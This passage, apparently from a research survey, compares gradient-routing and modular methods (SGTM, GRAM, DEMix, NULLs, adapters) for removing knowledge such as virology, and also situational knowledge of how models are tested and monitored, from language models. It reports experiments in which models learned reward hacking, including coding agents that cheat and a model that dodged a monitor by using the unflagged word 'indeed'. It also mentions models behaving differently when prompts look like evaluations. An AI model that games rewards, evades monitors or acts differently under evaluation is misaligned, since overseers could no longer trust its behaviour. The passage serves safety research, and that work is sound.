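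The comparison somewhat favours SGTM. Its finished model was slightly worse on general subjects than the finished filtered models, so matching the losses means comparing it with filtered models that hadn't finished training. A developer with a fixed budget would compare the finished models. Their compute ratios on biology were about 0.01 for SGTM, 0.05 for the weak filter and 0.04 for the strict one, so all three had removed nearly everything this measure can detect. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM gained 0.04 on biology and lost about 0.3 on the neighbouring subjects. That is a poor trade unless small remnants of the target knowledge are dangerous. Shilov and colleagues think they could be, since a more capable model may learn a lot from a few missed documents.

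The same experiment tested the argument for masking parameter gradients. Every version of routing had the same number of heads and neurons set aside:

| Method | What it does with target text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Masks the slopes of all shared parameters | Best trade-off between biology and other subjects |
| SGTM with open output weights | Lets target text change the output weights of MLP layers and attention | Better than SGTM on other subjects, but a worse trade-off than SGTM or either filter |
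| SGTM on the first MLP weights only | Also lets target text change all the attention heads | Same pattern |
| Activation-gradient masks, as in Cloud and colleagues | Blocks slopes at shared activations in some layers | Trade-off like the weak filter's, but much slower learning |
| Activation masking | Switches shared parameters off during prediction | Trade-off like the weak filter's, with slower learning |

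The version with open output weights differs from SGTM only in the gap described above, and its worse trade-off suggests that a meaningful amount of biology gets through that gap. The evidence on disturbance is also fairly strong, since the model with activation-gradient masks finished training with about the same losses as the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. Some of this slowdown could be due to the choice of layers, which also differed from SGTM's. Shilov and colleagues consider the version that masks only the first MLP weights close to Memorization Sinks, but it has no identifiers for individual documents, so its result is weak evidence about that method.

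Strict masks also limit how well the model learns the target. Before any deletion, the SGTM model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15. The shared parameters helped it predict biology text but couldn't learn from it, and there were few removable parameters. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a model without the knowledge, but it does to one who also wants a version with it, perhaps to study how a model with situational knowledge behaves. For that case, Shilov and colleagues tried looser masks. They set aside 256 neurons per block and let target text change the embeddings and the MLP output weights. The ratio on biology rose to 0.70 before deletion and fell to 0.12 after it, so the model learned much more about biology, but the removal was less complete.

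## Separate modules that can be switched off

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to produce models with and without knowledge of a subject from one training run. It keeps knowledge of each removable subject in a separate module, and the developer chooses after training which modules to leave on.

### How GRAM works

GRAM leaves a transformer's attention heads and embeddings as they are and changes only the MLP layers. Each block has one large MLP, called the core, and a small extra MLP, or module, for each removable subject. The output of the layer is

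h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. Since the layer simply adds the outputs, a module amounts to a group of extra neurons with a single switch.

In a conference abstract, Roland and colleagues called GRAM a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts. Most mixture-of-experts models have a router, a trained component that selects which parts of the network process each token, but GRAM does not. The label on a batch determines the module during training, and the developer chooses the modules afterwards.

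The shared parameters are everything outside the modules, including the attention heads and embeddings. Training treats the two kinds of labelled batch differently:

| Batch | What runs | What updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Shared parameters, sometimes with one randomly chosen module | Everything that runs |
| Target text on one subject | Shared parameters and that subject's module | The module always, the shared parameters sometimes |

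Three settings control this process:

- The auxiliary factor is how heavily training samples a subject's text. The developer sets it separately for each subject and cuts some general text when raising it, so that the total amount of training stays the same.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of target text also updates the shared parameters.
- The core robustness is the probability that a random module runs on a batch of general text.

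Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, which freezes the shared parameters whenever the model learns from target text. This is equivalent to an auxiliary spread of zero. The main experiments used a spread of 0.3 or 0.5, so the shared parameters learned from a good deal of target text.

### Measuring what is left

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, on all the text and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to those measurements:

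L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, L(s) is the loss after that many steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a loss ℓ:

L⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of another model is that number for its final loss, divided by the same number for the baseline's final loss:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ_model) / L⁻¹(ℓ_baseline)

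Suppose A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 3.98. A model with a loss of 4.27 matches the baseline's loss at 5,000 steps, so its ratio is 0.5. A loss of 5.01 corresponds to 1,000 steps and a ratio of 0.1. In this example, a 7% increase in loss halves the ratio. The ratio is above 1 if a model ends with a lower loss than the baseline.

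A filtered model, which never saw a subject in training, still scores well above zero on it, because general text contains most of the grammar and vocabulary needed to predict the next word. The filtered model's ratio is therefore the baseline for comparison.

### What the settings do

The two-parameter model from the previous section illustrates auxiliary spread. Suppose target text updates the removable parameter r at every step but the shared parameter s only with probability p. With the same step size of 0.5, s ends on average at p/(1 + p). That is 0 when p is 0, one third when p is 0.5, and one half when p is 1, as in ordinary training. By the time s is updated, r has often already corrected part of the error, which leaves less for s to correct.

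Roland and colleagues found that, in a small model trained on children's stories, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. But the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. The shared parameters had learned useful things from the target text, including some of what the developer wanted to delete.

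Core robustness mainly affects how well the model handles general text with modules on or off. With core robustness at zero, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never run on general text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the score with every module off fell to 0.79, because general text had never trained the shared parameters alone and they had come to depend on the modules. Expand, Route, Ablate risks the same dependence on its added neurons by leaving them on throughout training.

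A developer who never intends to deploy the model with its module on could set core robustness to zero and keep the 0.98. Removal would be slightly less effective, since the ratio on removed topics was 0.77 at zero and 0.71 at the top of the range.

There is no comparable sweep for auxiliary factor. Raising it trains a module more on its subject, which should improve the model when that module is on. The shared parameters can also learn more from target text as a result, unless auxiliary spread is zero.

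### Results when every label is right

The story experiment used two million short stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made four topics removable, including alien encounters and stories about a deadline, and treated the other 44 as general text. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one removable topic each.

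The single GRAM model scored close to all five filtered models. It averaged 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on topics with their module on, and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.96, 0.96 and 0.78 for the filtered models. In one example, the prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

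They also divided a fixed amount of target text among more topics, up to 20. The ratios on general text and retained topics stayed at about 0.9, while the ratio on removed topics rose slightly but stayed at or below 0.74. A developer could therefore split a subject into several modules, at least when the parts are as distinct as story topics.

The more realistic experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each with about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the corpus. General scientific papers went through the same processing as the papers on removable subjects, so that a module couldn't improve its score just by learning how papers are formatted. Each module had 49.2 million parameters and was a tenth as wide as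 the core.

GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. With its module on, the model reached about 0.98 on virology, using an auxiliary spread of 0.5 and an auxiliary factor of 3 or 4. If a factor of 3 means three passes over the text, the shared parameters learned from about 40 million × 3 × 0.5 = 60 million tokens of virology, more than the 40 million in a single ordinary pass. In that case, blocking updates can't fully explain the removal. The module presumably learned the subject early and left the shared parameters little error to correct, as r does in the two-parameter model.

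This is encouraging for subjects like virology, which have their own vocabulary. Relying on it for situational knowledge would be riskier. If training on ordinary machine learning text already lets the shared parameters predict most of a sentence about safety testing, they may learn the rest as quickly as the module does. A low auxiliary spread would be the cautious choice, though it gives up some useful general learning.

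### Turning on several modules at once

Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. When every label is present, GRAM never trains with more than one module on, so it wasn't obvious that combining modules would work. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone. They have no clear explanation for this.

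This result would be useful to a developer who divides situational knowledge into several modules. A model used as a research assistant might need the module for general facts about language models but not the ones for particular safety tests and monitoring systems. A single training run could provide that combination and others to compare it with. However, these topics would overlap much more than the four subjects in the experiment do. Text about a safety test usually includes some information about how developers train models, so the same fact could end up in two modules, and switching off one would leave it in the other.

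### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, and 1% as much target text. They reported results with only the virology module on. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, and the ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew.

Filtering showed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suspect that most of what a small baseline learns about a specialised subject is ordinary language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger baseline gains more from the specialised facts, so a model without those facts falls further behind.

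The evidence at the largest sizes has two weaknesses. The models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters were trained only once each, compared with three times for each smaller model, so there is no estimate of how much their results would vary by chance. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did better on virology than the trend predicts, which Roland and colleagues regard as an anomaly.

They trace the anomaly to a change in how the program combined gradients. The program processes a large batch in pieces, then adds their gradients together. In the smaller GRAM runs, the method of adding them diluted what each module learned from its own subject, and a higher auxiliary factor compensated. The 5-billion-parameter run used a better method that kept the gradients separate, but its auxiliary factor stayed high. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters with the factor at 1, the better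 method raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. So the anomaly probably has little bearing on removal, but the retained figures at different sizes come from different procedures.

A more important caveat, which Roland and colleagues point out in their summary, is that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They are worse only relative to a baseline that has also improved. The absolute level matters for situational knowledge, because whether a model can work out that it is in training depends on what it knows and can infer, not on how it compares with an unfiltered model of the same size. Even if the scaling results hold perfectly, a large model with its situational module off might still understand its situation better than a small model trained on everything.

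All of these models are much smaller than frontier systems, and the scores measure next-token prediction rather than what a model can do. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### DEMix

GRAM takes the idea of a separate module for each subject from *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which replaced every MLP layer with eight full-sized MLPs, called experts, one for each kind of text in the corpus. For example, court opinions trained one expert and Reddit comments trained another. The MLP layers had no shared core, but all the text trained the same attention heads and embeddings.

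Gururangan and colleagues tested deletion by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. In their smallest model, switching off an expert raised the average perplexity on its kind of text from 18.2 to 28.5. A model retrained without that kind of text scored 30.6, so most of the specialised learning had evidently gone into the experts. However, they warn that deleting an expert doesn't guarantee the model has forgotten the text, because the text also trained the shared attention heads and embeddings.

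DEMix works best when each expert has plenty of text. In Roland and colleagues' story experiment, it scored only 0.18 on retained topics. They attribute this to the lack of a core, which means each expert has to learn the basics of language from its own small share of the stories. That explanation is less convincing for DEMix's score of 0.25 on general stories, since the general expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. Still, a full-sized expert seems a poor use of parameters for situational knowledge, which makes up a fraction of a percent of the corpus, because the expert would learn a lot of grammar that the rest of the model already has.

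### NULLs

The number of modules in GRAM and DEMix grows with the number of subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this by giving each source a random selection of neurons from one common pool. Its models, called NULLs, extend Memorization Sinks so that the developer can switch off one source's neurons instead of deleting the whole pool. A source can be a single document or a collection on one topic.

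A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with each of about six million articles treated as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article used 100. Two articles therefore shared an average of 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer, so the developer could switch off one article's sinks with little effect on any other article.

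To test this, they asked the model fill-in-the-blank questions, first with the article's own sinks active and then with those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that appeared in only one article but kept facts that appeared in several. Some facts from a single article also survived, but a model retrained without the article could predict most of these too, because it had inferred them from other text. Situational knowledge that a model can infer would presumably survive too.

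In another experiment, closer to removing a whole subject, Ghosal and colleagues grouped a web corpus into 5,000 topics, added the seven Harry Potter books as a single source, and trained a model on both. When the books' sinks were switched off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained only on the web text.

Like Memorization Sinks, NULLs rely on interference from other text, rather than masks, to keep source-specific facts out of the shared neurons. GRAM with an auxiliary spread of 1 works similarly, and on the stories it removed topics much less thoroughly than GRAM with a spread of 0. The comparison is loose because NULLs and GRAM differ in other ways, but it suggests that relying on interference alone is risky for a topic that resembles the rest of the corpus.

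The developer must also define the sources before training. This is easy for Harry Potter, which comes in seven books with clear boundaries, but harder for situational knowledge. A program that sorts web pages by topic would probably scatter that knowledge among software, business news and science fiction, and each group's sinks would hold part of it along with much that the developer wants to keep.

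### Adapters on a filtered model

The simplest alternative is to filter out the target text, train a model on the rest, and then add the target knowledge back in a detachable part. The usual choice for that part is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The developer freezes a table of weights W and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses

W + BA

In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 ≈ 10.2 million numbers. With a rank of 128, B and A together have 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) ≈ 1.0 million. Roland and colleagues trained one such adapter for each subject, on a mixture of that subject's text and general text. Deleting the adapter restores the filtered model exactly.

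This gives adapters a guarantee that GRAM lacks. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) defines non-interference for models trained on restricted data. If two training sets differ only in text that a user isn't allowed to access, models trained on them must give that user identical outputs. A filtered model with its adapter deleted meets this condition, because the target text never influenced it. GRAM generally doesn't, because its shared parameters learn from some target text and from general text processed with a module on.

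The guarantee depends on correct labels, but so does every result in this comparison. On the stories, the average compute ratios were:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The adapters scored lower on removed topics, but they also did worse on general stories, so the lower score isn't a clear advantage. All the methods except filtering had the same total budget, so training the adapters left less for the underlying model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, where target text was a much smaller share of the corpus, GRAM and the adapters performed about equally well. They remained close up to 5 billion parameters.

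### What routing adds when all the text has labels

The two methods differ in their training procedure rather than in the shape of their modules. Roland and colleagues trained some 100-million-parameter models with GRAM's procedure but used low-rank adapters as modules, and trained others with the adapter procedure but used small MLPs. The results depended on the procedure and hardly at all on the shape. Ward and colleagues also combined routing with adapters in their reinforcement learning experiment, planning to keep one adapter and delete another.

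Routing changes when the model sees target text and which parameters learn from it. If auxiliary spread and core robustness are both zero, the shared parameters learn only from general text with every module off, so deleting the modules in effect leaves a model trained on filtered data. Raising these settings lets the shared parameters benefit from target text and prepares them to work with different modules, but somewhat reduces the separation.

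One measured benefit of GRAM over adapters is that its modules can be combined. Turning on all four adapters at once made the 800-million-parameter model worse at every kind of text, while GRAM's modules worked together without this problem. Adapters may also lack the capacity to learn a large body of target text. Roland and colleagues note that their experiments favoured adapters because they used little target text and a single pass. However, GRAM requires changes throughout pretraining, whereas a developer can train an adapter at any later time.

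These benefits are very small for a single subject that the deployed model should never know. With complete and correct labels, a developer could filter out the situational text, then train an adapter on it if a knowledgeable version were useful for research. Routing is much more attractive when labels are missing. With half of them gone, GRAM removed far more than filtering or adapters did. That result is the main reason to use GRAM on this subject, since a classifier would surely miss some text about a model's situation.

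### A module for situational knowledge

The design of such a module has to be inferred from experiments on other subjects. In a model like the 800-million-parameter one, it would consist of 640 extra neurons in each of the 24 blocks. The developer would put the passages labelled as target text in separate batches, because GRAM's switches apply to a whole batch. The developer would put general machine learning text in the general batches, where the shared parameters could learn from it while the module was off.

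If the deployed model will always run without the module, a core robustness of zero or slightly above and a low auxiliary spread seem right. The auxiliary factor would need to be high enough for the module to learn the subject well, because a module that has learned little can't take over much of the learning from unlabelled text.

The most useful product might be the pair of models, one with the module and one without. Researchers could give both the same safety tests and see whether the version with situational knowledge behaves differently, for example by performing better when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Because the two would have the same shared parameters, the comparison would avoid the chance differences between separately trained models. A difference in behaviour might still not come from situational knowledge alone, because the module would probably also contain some machine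 learning knowledge.

Teaching the model to act as an assistant would be harder to fit into the design. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, would affect the separation. Most instruction examples have nothing to do with virology, but many would convey situational knowledge, because an example in which an AI system answers a user shows that the model is an AI system with users. If developers routed all such examples to the module, removing it would also remove the model's training as an assistant. If the examples trained the shared parameters instead, those parameters would learn at least that the model is an AI assistant, so a module could realistically hold only the more specific knowledge of how developers train, test and monitor it.

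## What happens to text nobody labelled

Any classifier for situational text would miss some of it, and gradient routing trains the whole network on the missed text without a mask. In experiments, the shared parameters have often learned far less from such text than a model trained on filtered data does. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once labelled text has made the removable parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject mainly updates those parameters too. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering.

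### How absorption works

In the two-parameter model, each unmasked step moves both s and r by half the remaining error. If the first text containing a fact is unlabelled, both rise to 0.5, and deleting r leaves half the fact in s.

Now suppose labelled text came first and raised r to 0.9 while the mask held s at 0. When an unlabelled repeat of the fact arrives, the error is only 0.1, so s moves by 0.05. In general, the first unlabelled text moves s by

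0.5 × (1 − r)

No mask stops unlabelled text from updating s. s learns little from this text because the network already predicts it well. However, some unlabelled text will arrive before r has learned anything, and nothing in this model later removes what s learns from it. Putting labelled target text early in training might therefore help.

Cloud and colleagues explain absorption as follows. Routing some of the text on a subject to the removable parameters creates features there that are useful for the subject more broadly. These features are also active when the network processes related unlabelled text, so they reduce its errors on that text. The shared parameters then have less to learn from it.

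This explanation holds only if the removable parameters are active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a version of DEMix in which one expert handled labelled stories about trees and another handled everything else, including the unlabelled tree stories. The tree expert couldn't reduce errors on stories it never processed. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting that expert lowered the loss on tree stories. Adapters on a filtered model have the same problem, because the developer adds them after the shared parameters have learned from the unlabelled text.

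Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects that could both contribute. They call the smaller error in the example above inoculation, and reserve the word absorption for a change in how each update divides between the two sets of parameters. Suppose the prediction is a·s + b·r, where a and b are how strongly a shared and a removable neuron respond to the text, and s and r are the weights on those neurons. A training step changes s in proportion to a and r in proportion to b, so their contributions to the prediction change in proportion to a² and b². If the removable neuron responds three times as strongly as the shared one, the change in r makes 90% of the correction.

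### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by removing them from a random share of the Spanish in the bilingual stories. They trained a 64-million-parameter model for one pass through 1.2 billion tokens, 718 million of them Spanish. The removable parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. For comparison, they trained filtered models on only the English and the unlabelled Spanish.

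With filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories remained in the data. With SGTM it dropped more slowly, and it was higher than with filtering whenever any labels were missing. When 1% of the Spanish had no label, the SGTM model finished with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained on no Spanish. Its English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's, which had reached a similar English loss after 80% of its training.

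A high loss after a deletion can overstate how much Spanish the model has lost, because the model may give Spanish words far too low a probability even if much of its Spanish is intact. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues trained one extra number per token to adjust that token's probability before they measured these losses. They weighted English 100 times as heavily as Spanish in this step, so that recovering Spanish would not damage English.

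### Measuring leakage

To measure how much the unlabelled Spanish taught the remaining parameters, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them roughly how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach a given Spanish loss. They define leakage as

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the SGTM model's loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

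When 20% of the Spanish had no label, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the two counts, was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas for filtering it is 1 by definition.

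These figures help in choosing the classifier's threshold. In the example corpus of 1 billion tokens, a strict classifier with 70% recall left 6 million tokens of target text unlabelled. At a leakage of 0.02, the shared parameters would learn as much from those tokens as from 120,000 tokens in ordinary training. A filter with 98% recall would leave 400,000 tokens in the data, so routing would remove more of the target knowledge as long as leakage stayed below 400,000 / 6 million ≈ 0.067. Routing would also lose much less of the useful text.

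However, 120,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, which is enough to describe several safety tests in detail. Leakage is also an average, so it doesn't show which facts leaked.

Two problems could bias the leakage measurement in opposite directions. Shilov and colleagues calculated leakage without the probability correction, so some of the apparent removal may only be suppression of Spanish words. Labelled Spanish could change the embeddings in this experiment, so some of the Spanish that remained may have come from labelled text.

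Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, at every share of missing labels. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging because research on data poisoning suggests that a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence a model of any size, which would make filtering less reliable as models grow. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the largest trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. Its removable parameters had more labelled Spanish to learn from, which may explain part of the trend. The number of unlabelled tokens grew too, so a lower leakage ratio doesn't necessarily mean less Spanish leaked in total.

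### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with missing labels on more realistic text. They trained 400-million-parameter models on the same mixture of general text and four removable subjects as before, but hid the labels on half of all training data. Each unlabelled batch ran through and updated the shared parameters and all four modules. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled batches as general text.

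With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99, so general damage can't explain most of the difference. The equal scores for filtering and adapters also fit the explanation above, since neither has removable parameters active when the model first reads the unlabelled text.

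To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from about 10% of the width of an ordinary MLP layer to 1.25%. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the modules were now active for half of all training, most of it on general text. Larger modules would have learned general skills that the model would lose when the modules were turned off. If so, missing labels limit how large a module for situational knowledge could be.

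Ward and colleagues found a similar benefit in a 32-billion-parameter model using fewer labels. They fine-tuned it on records of coding agents, about half of which cheated, and labelled a random 20% of the cheating records. They then deleted the removable neurons and prompted the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never cheated, whereas a model trained only on honest records cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and the same network trained without routing cheated on about 80%. They trained only one model per method, and the result, like the previous one, concerns a habit rather than factual knowledge.

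### Is absorption the explanation?

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but say they have not confirmed this directly. The most direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured how strongly each test story would change each set of parameters. They calculated the story's gradient without any masks and divided its size by the size of the parameters.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the shared ones, and English stories did the opposite. The removable parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, and all of these results are consistent with absorption.

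The evidence from the shared parameters is weaker. Spanish text updated them nearly as much as English text did, although very little Spanish remained after the deletion in the other tests. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. A Spanish story might change the shared parameters in ways that have little to do with Spanish, such as improving how the model handles plots, but they didn't test this.

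Dividing by the size of the parameters can also hide large updates. Suppose the removable parameters have size 1 and a gradient of 0.03, while the shared parameters have size 6 and a gradient of 0.06. The relative gradients are 0.03 and 0.01, yet the larger gradient is in the shared parameters. The model used for this test had trained with every label correct, so the measurements show what happens after complete specialisation, but not how specialisation develops when labels are missing.

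Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small reinforcement learning experiments and did not find a strong separation. They call their evidence for absorption weak. But their 32-billion-parameter experiment suggests that inoculation isn't the full explanation. Routing worked better than training one adapter on the labelled cheating, then freezing it while a second adapter trained on everything else. The frozen adapter could reduce errors on unlabelled cheating, but it couldn't absorb any of the updates.

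There is stronger evidence that gradient routing helps when labels are missing at random than for why it helps. Understanding why matters for situational knowledge because it would help predict which kinds of unlabelled text the removable parameters can absorb.

### When the missing labels follow a pattern

Spanish is an easy case because a few words are almost always enough to identify the language, so the network can easily detect when the removable parameters are relevant. Labels were also missing at random, so every unlabelled story had many labelled ones like it.

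Real labelling errors are less random. The biology filter built by O'Brien and colleagues passed documents with too few blocklisted words without further checks, and these were 91.58% of the pretraining documents. A dangerous document that avoided the usual vocabulary would therefore have passed. The keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used for text about AI has the same weakness. They say it captures most references to AI systems, and the ones it misses presumably use none of its terms.

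Labelling whole documents can leave relevant passages unlabelled. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 study of medical text, a classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but a document-level classifier labelled only 18% as medical. So at least about 59% of documents contained some apparently medical content but had no medical label. Most of these were probably about something else and mentioned medicine only in passing.

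Some experiments suggest that absorption can extend to kinds of text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model while routing the token for "California" to one of the numbers that each block passes to the next. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. In their virology experiment, they routed only 20 tokens, but after the deletion and retraining, the loss on the other tokens in virology texts was still 0.171 above its original level, a much larger rise than on general web text.

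Ward and colleagues tested blind spots more directly by training a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged the first three words but not "indeed". When they penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, penalising or filtering out flagged answers kept flagged cheating low but left unflagged cheating high. Routing left less cheating overall than any other method they tested.

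In some of these environments, the model kept producing unflagged cheating throughout training, so the shared parameters could have learned it. Those environments are a better test than the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, where the unflagged kinds of cheating never became common. But the flagged and unflagged cases were similar, as with "indeed" and "actually" or California and Oregon, and Ward and colleagues warn that routing can fail when what the removable parameters learn from flagged cases doesn't generalise to unflagged ones.

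In the two-parameter model, suppose labelled text about one fact has raised r to 0.9, but the removable parameters supply only 0.2 of the answer for a related fact. The first unlabelled text about the related fact then moves s by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, not much less than the 0.5 it would move without any labelled text.

The Wikipedia experiment has natural labelling errors, since articles on medicine contain biology, but it leaves this question open. Shilov and colleagues tested the model on articles that the same classifier had labelled as biology. If the model had kept the biology found mainly in medical articles, that test could have missed it. *DETER* (2026), which describes a related method for training a model against medical text during pretraining, lists missed subdomains among the issues its experiments do not resolve.

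### What this means for situational knowledge

Absorption would probably work well for unlabelled text that resembles the labelled text. If a developer labels most papers about safety tests, the removable parameters should absorb much of what the model learns from the papers the developer missed. A news report about the same tests might also be similar enough for this to work. Fiction about machines that deceive their overseers is a harder case, because its language is so different from that of the papers.

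A model can learn things about its situation that no text states. For example, it might infer from many ordinary papers that developers test systems like itself before release. The removable parameters could learn part of this inference if they were active while the model trained on those papers. But SGTM switches them off for text confidently labelled as general, and GRAM does so for much of its general text, so the shared parameters would have to learn the inference on their own.

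Switching the removable parameters off creates a more serious problem when target text is put in the general class by mistake. Absorption can't happen with those parameters off, so the shared parameters would probably learn about as much from the text as in ordinary training. In the bilingual experiment, the text confidently classed as general contained no Spanish because Shilov and colleagues knew the true language of every story. A developer with a real corpus would not have this knowledge.

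In the example corpus, suppose the developer picks 10% of the text that the strict classifier did not flag and treats it as confident general text. About 600,000 of the 6 million missed target tokens would end up in that class. If those tokens have a leakage of 1 and the rest have a leakage of 0.02, the total is equivalent to 600,000 + 108,000 = 708,000 tokens. That is worse than the 400,000 tokens that the filter with 98% recall misses.

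The developer could avoid most of this by using two thresholds, a strict one for labelling target text and a lenient one for keeping suspicious text out of the general class. If the lenient threshold had 98% recall, about 40,000 target tokens would enter the general class, and the total would fall to roughly 160,000. But unless someone checked the suspicious text by hand, the lenient threshold would also exclude much of the machine learning text that the shared parameters need to train on alone.

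Researchers could test absorption of situational knowledge directly by removing labels from whole kinds of text instead of at random. They could label research papers and model documentation but leave news, fiction and forum posts unlabelled, then measure leakage separately on each kind. In a smaller experiment with the bilingual stories, they could label only Spanish stories about animals and test separately on Spanish stories about other things. If leakage stayed near 0.02 on the unlabelled kinds, the case for routing situational text would be much stronger. If it rose towards 1, the developer would need labelled examples of every important kind of text, and routing would lose much of its advantage over filtering.

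## Deleting the parameters and checking the result

After training, the developer deletes the removable parameters. In SGTM, this means setting the weights into and out of each removable neuron and attention head to zero. An MLP layer adds up one term per neuron, so the deletion removes only those neurons' terms from the sum.

Zeroing only the outgoing weights would have the same effect on the output as zeroing both sets, but the incoming weights would keep what the neuron had learned, and later training could reconnect it. When both sets are zero, training can't change either one. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's value, which is zero, and the gradient for the incoming weights passes back through the outgoing weights, which are also zero. If the model later relearns the subject, it does so through the shared parameters.

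Switching off a GRAM module is reversible because its weights stay in the model's files, so a developer would have to delete those weights before publishing the model.

The simplest check is to measure the loss on target text before and after the deletion. A large rise suggests that the deletion removed the knowledge, but it can have other causes.

### Suppressed words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

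p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u)

Here z_t is the score for token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model assigns "enzyme" a probability of 0.2 where it is the correct next word, which gives a loss of 1.6. If a deletion lowers the score for "enzyme" by 5 in every context, the probability drops to about 0.0017 and the loss rises to 6.4. The model still distinguishes the contexts where the word belongs, because the word's score remains higher there than elsewhere, and adding 5 to that score in every context would undo the damage.

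The correction that Shilov and colleagues applied to the Spanish losses, called logit calibration, does this. It adds one trainable number to each token's score, 50,257 in all, and leaves the rest of the model fixed. They choose the numbers to minimise

L_target + 100 · L_general

where the factor of 100 protects general text. Each number is the same in every context, so calibration can restore a word that the model has suppressed everywhere, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. They calibrate the filtered models too, using target text those models never trained on. Otherwise, a filtered model would look worse just because it didn't know how common the target words were.

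Calibration would probably be less useful for situational knowledge. Much of this knowledge is expressed in ordinary words, and raising their scores everywhere would harm predictions on general text, so the factor of 100 would keep the correction small. If the model had suppressed these words only in sentences about AI, the loss would stay high and the model could still have the knowledge.

### Which tokens got worse

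Average loss can also hide how the damage is distributed. In a text of 100 tokens, raising the loss by 10 on five tokens has the same effect on the average as raising it by 0.5 on all of them. In the first case, the model might predict most text on the subject as well as before.

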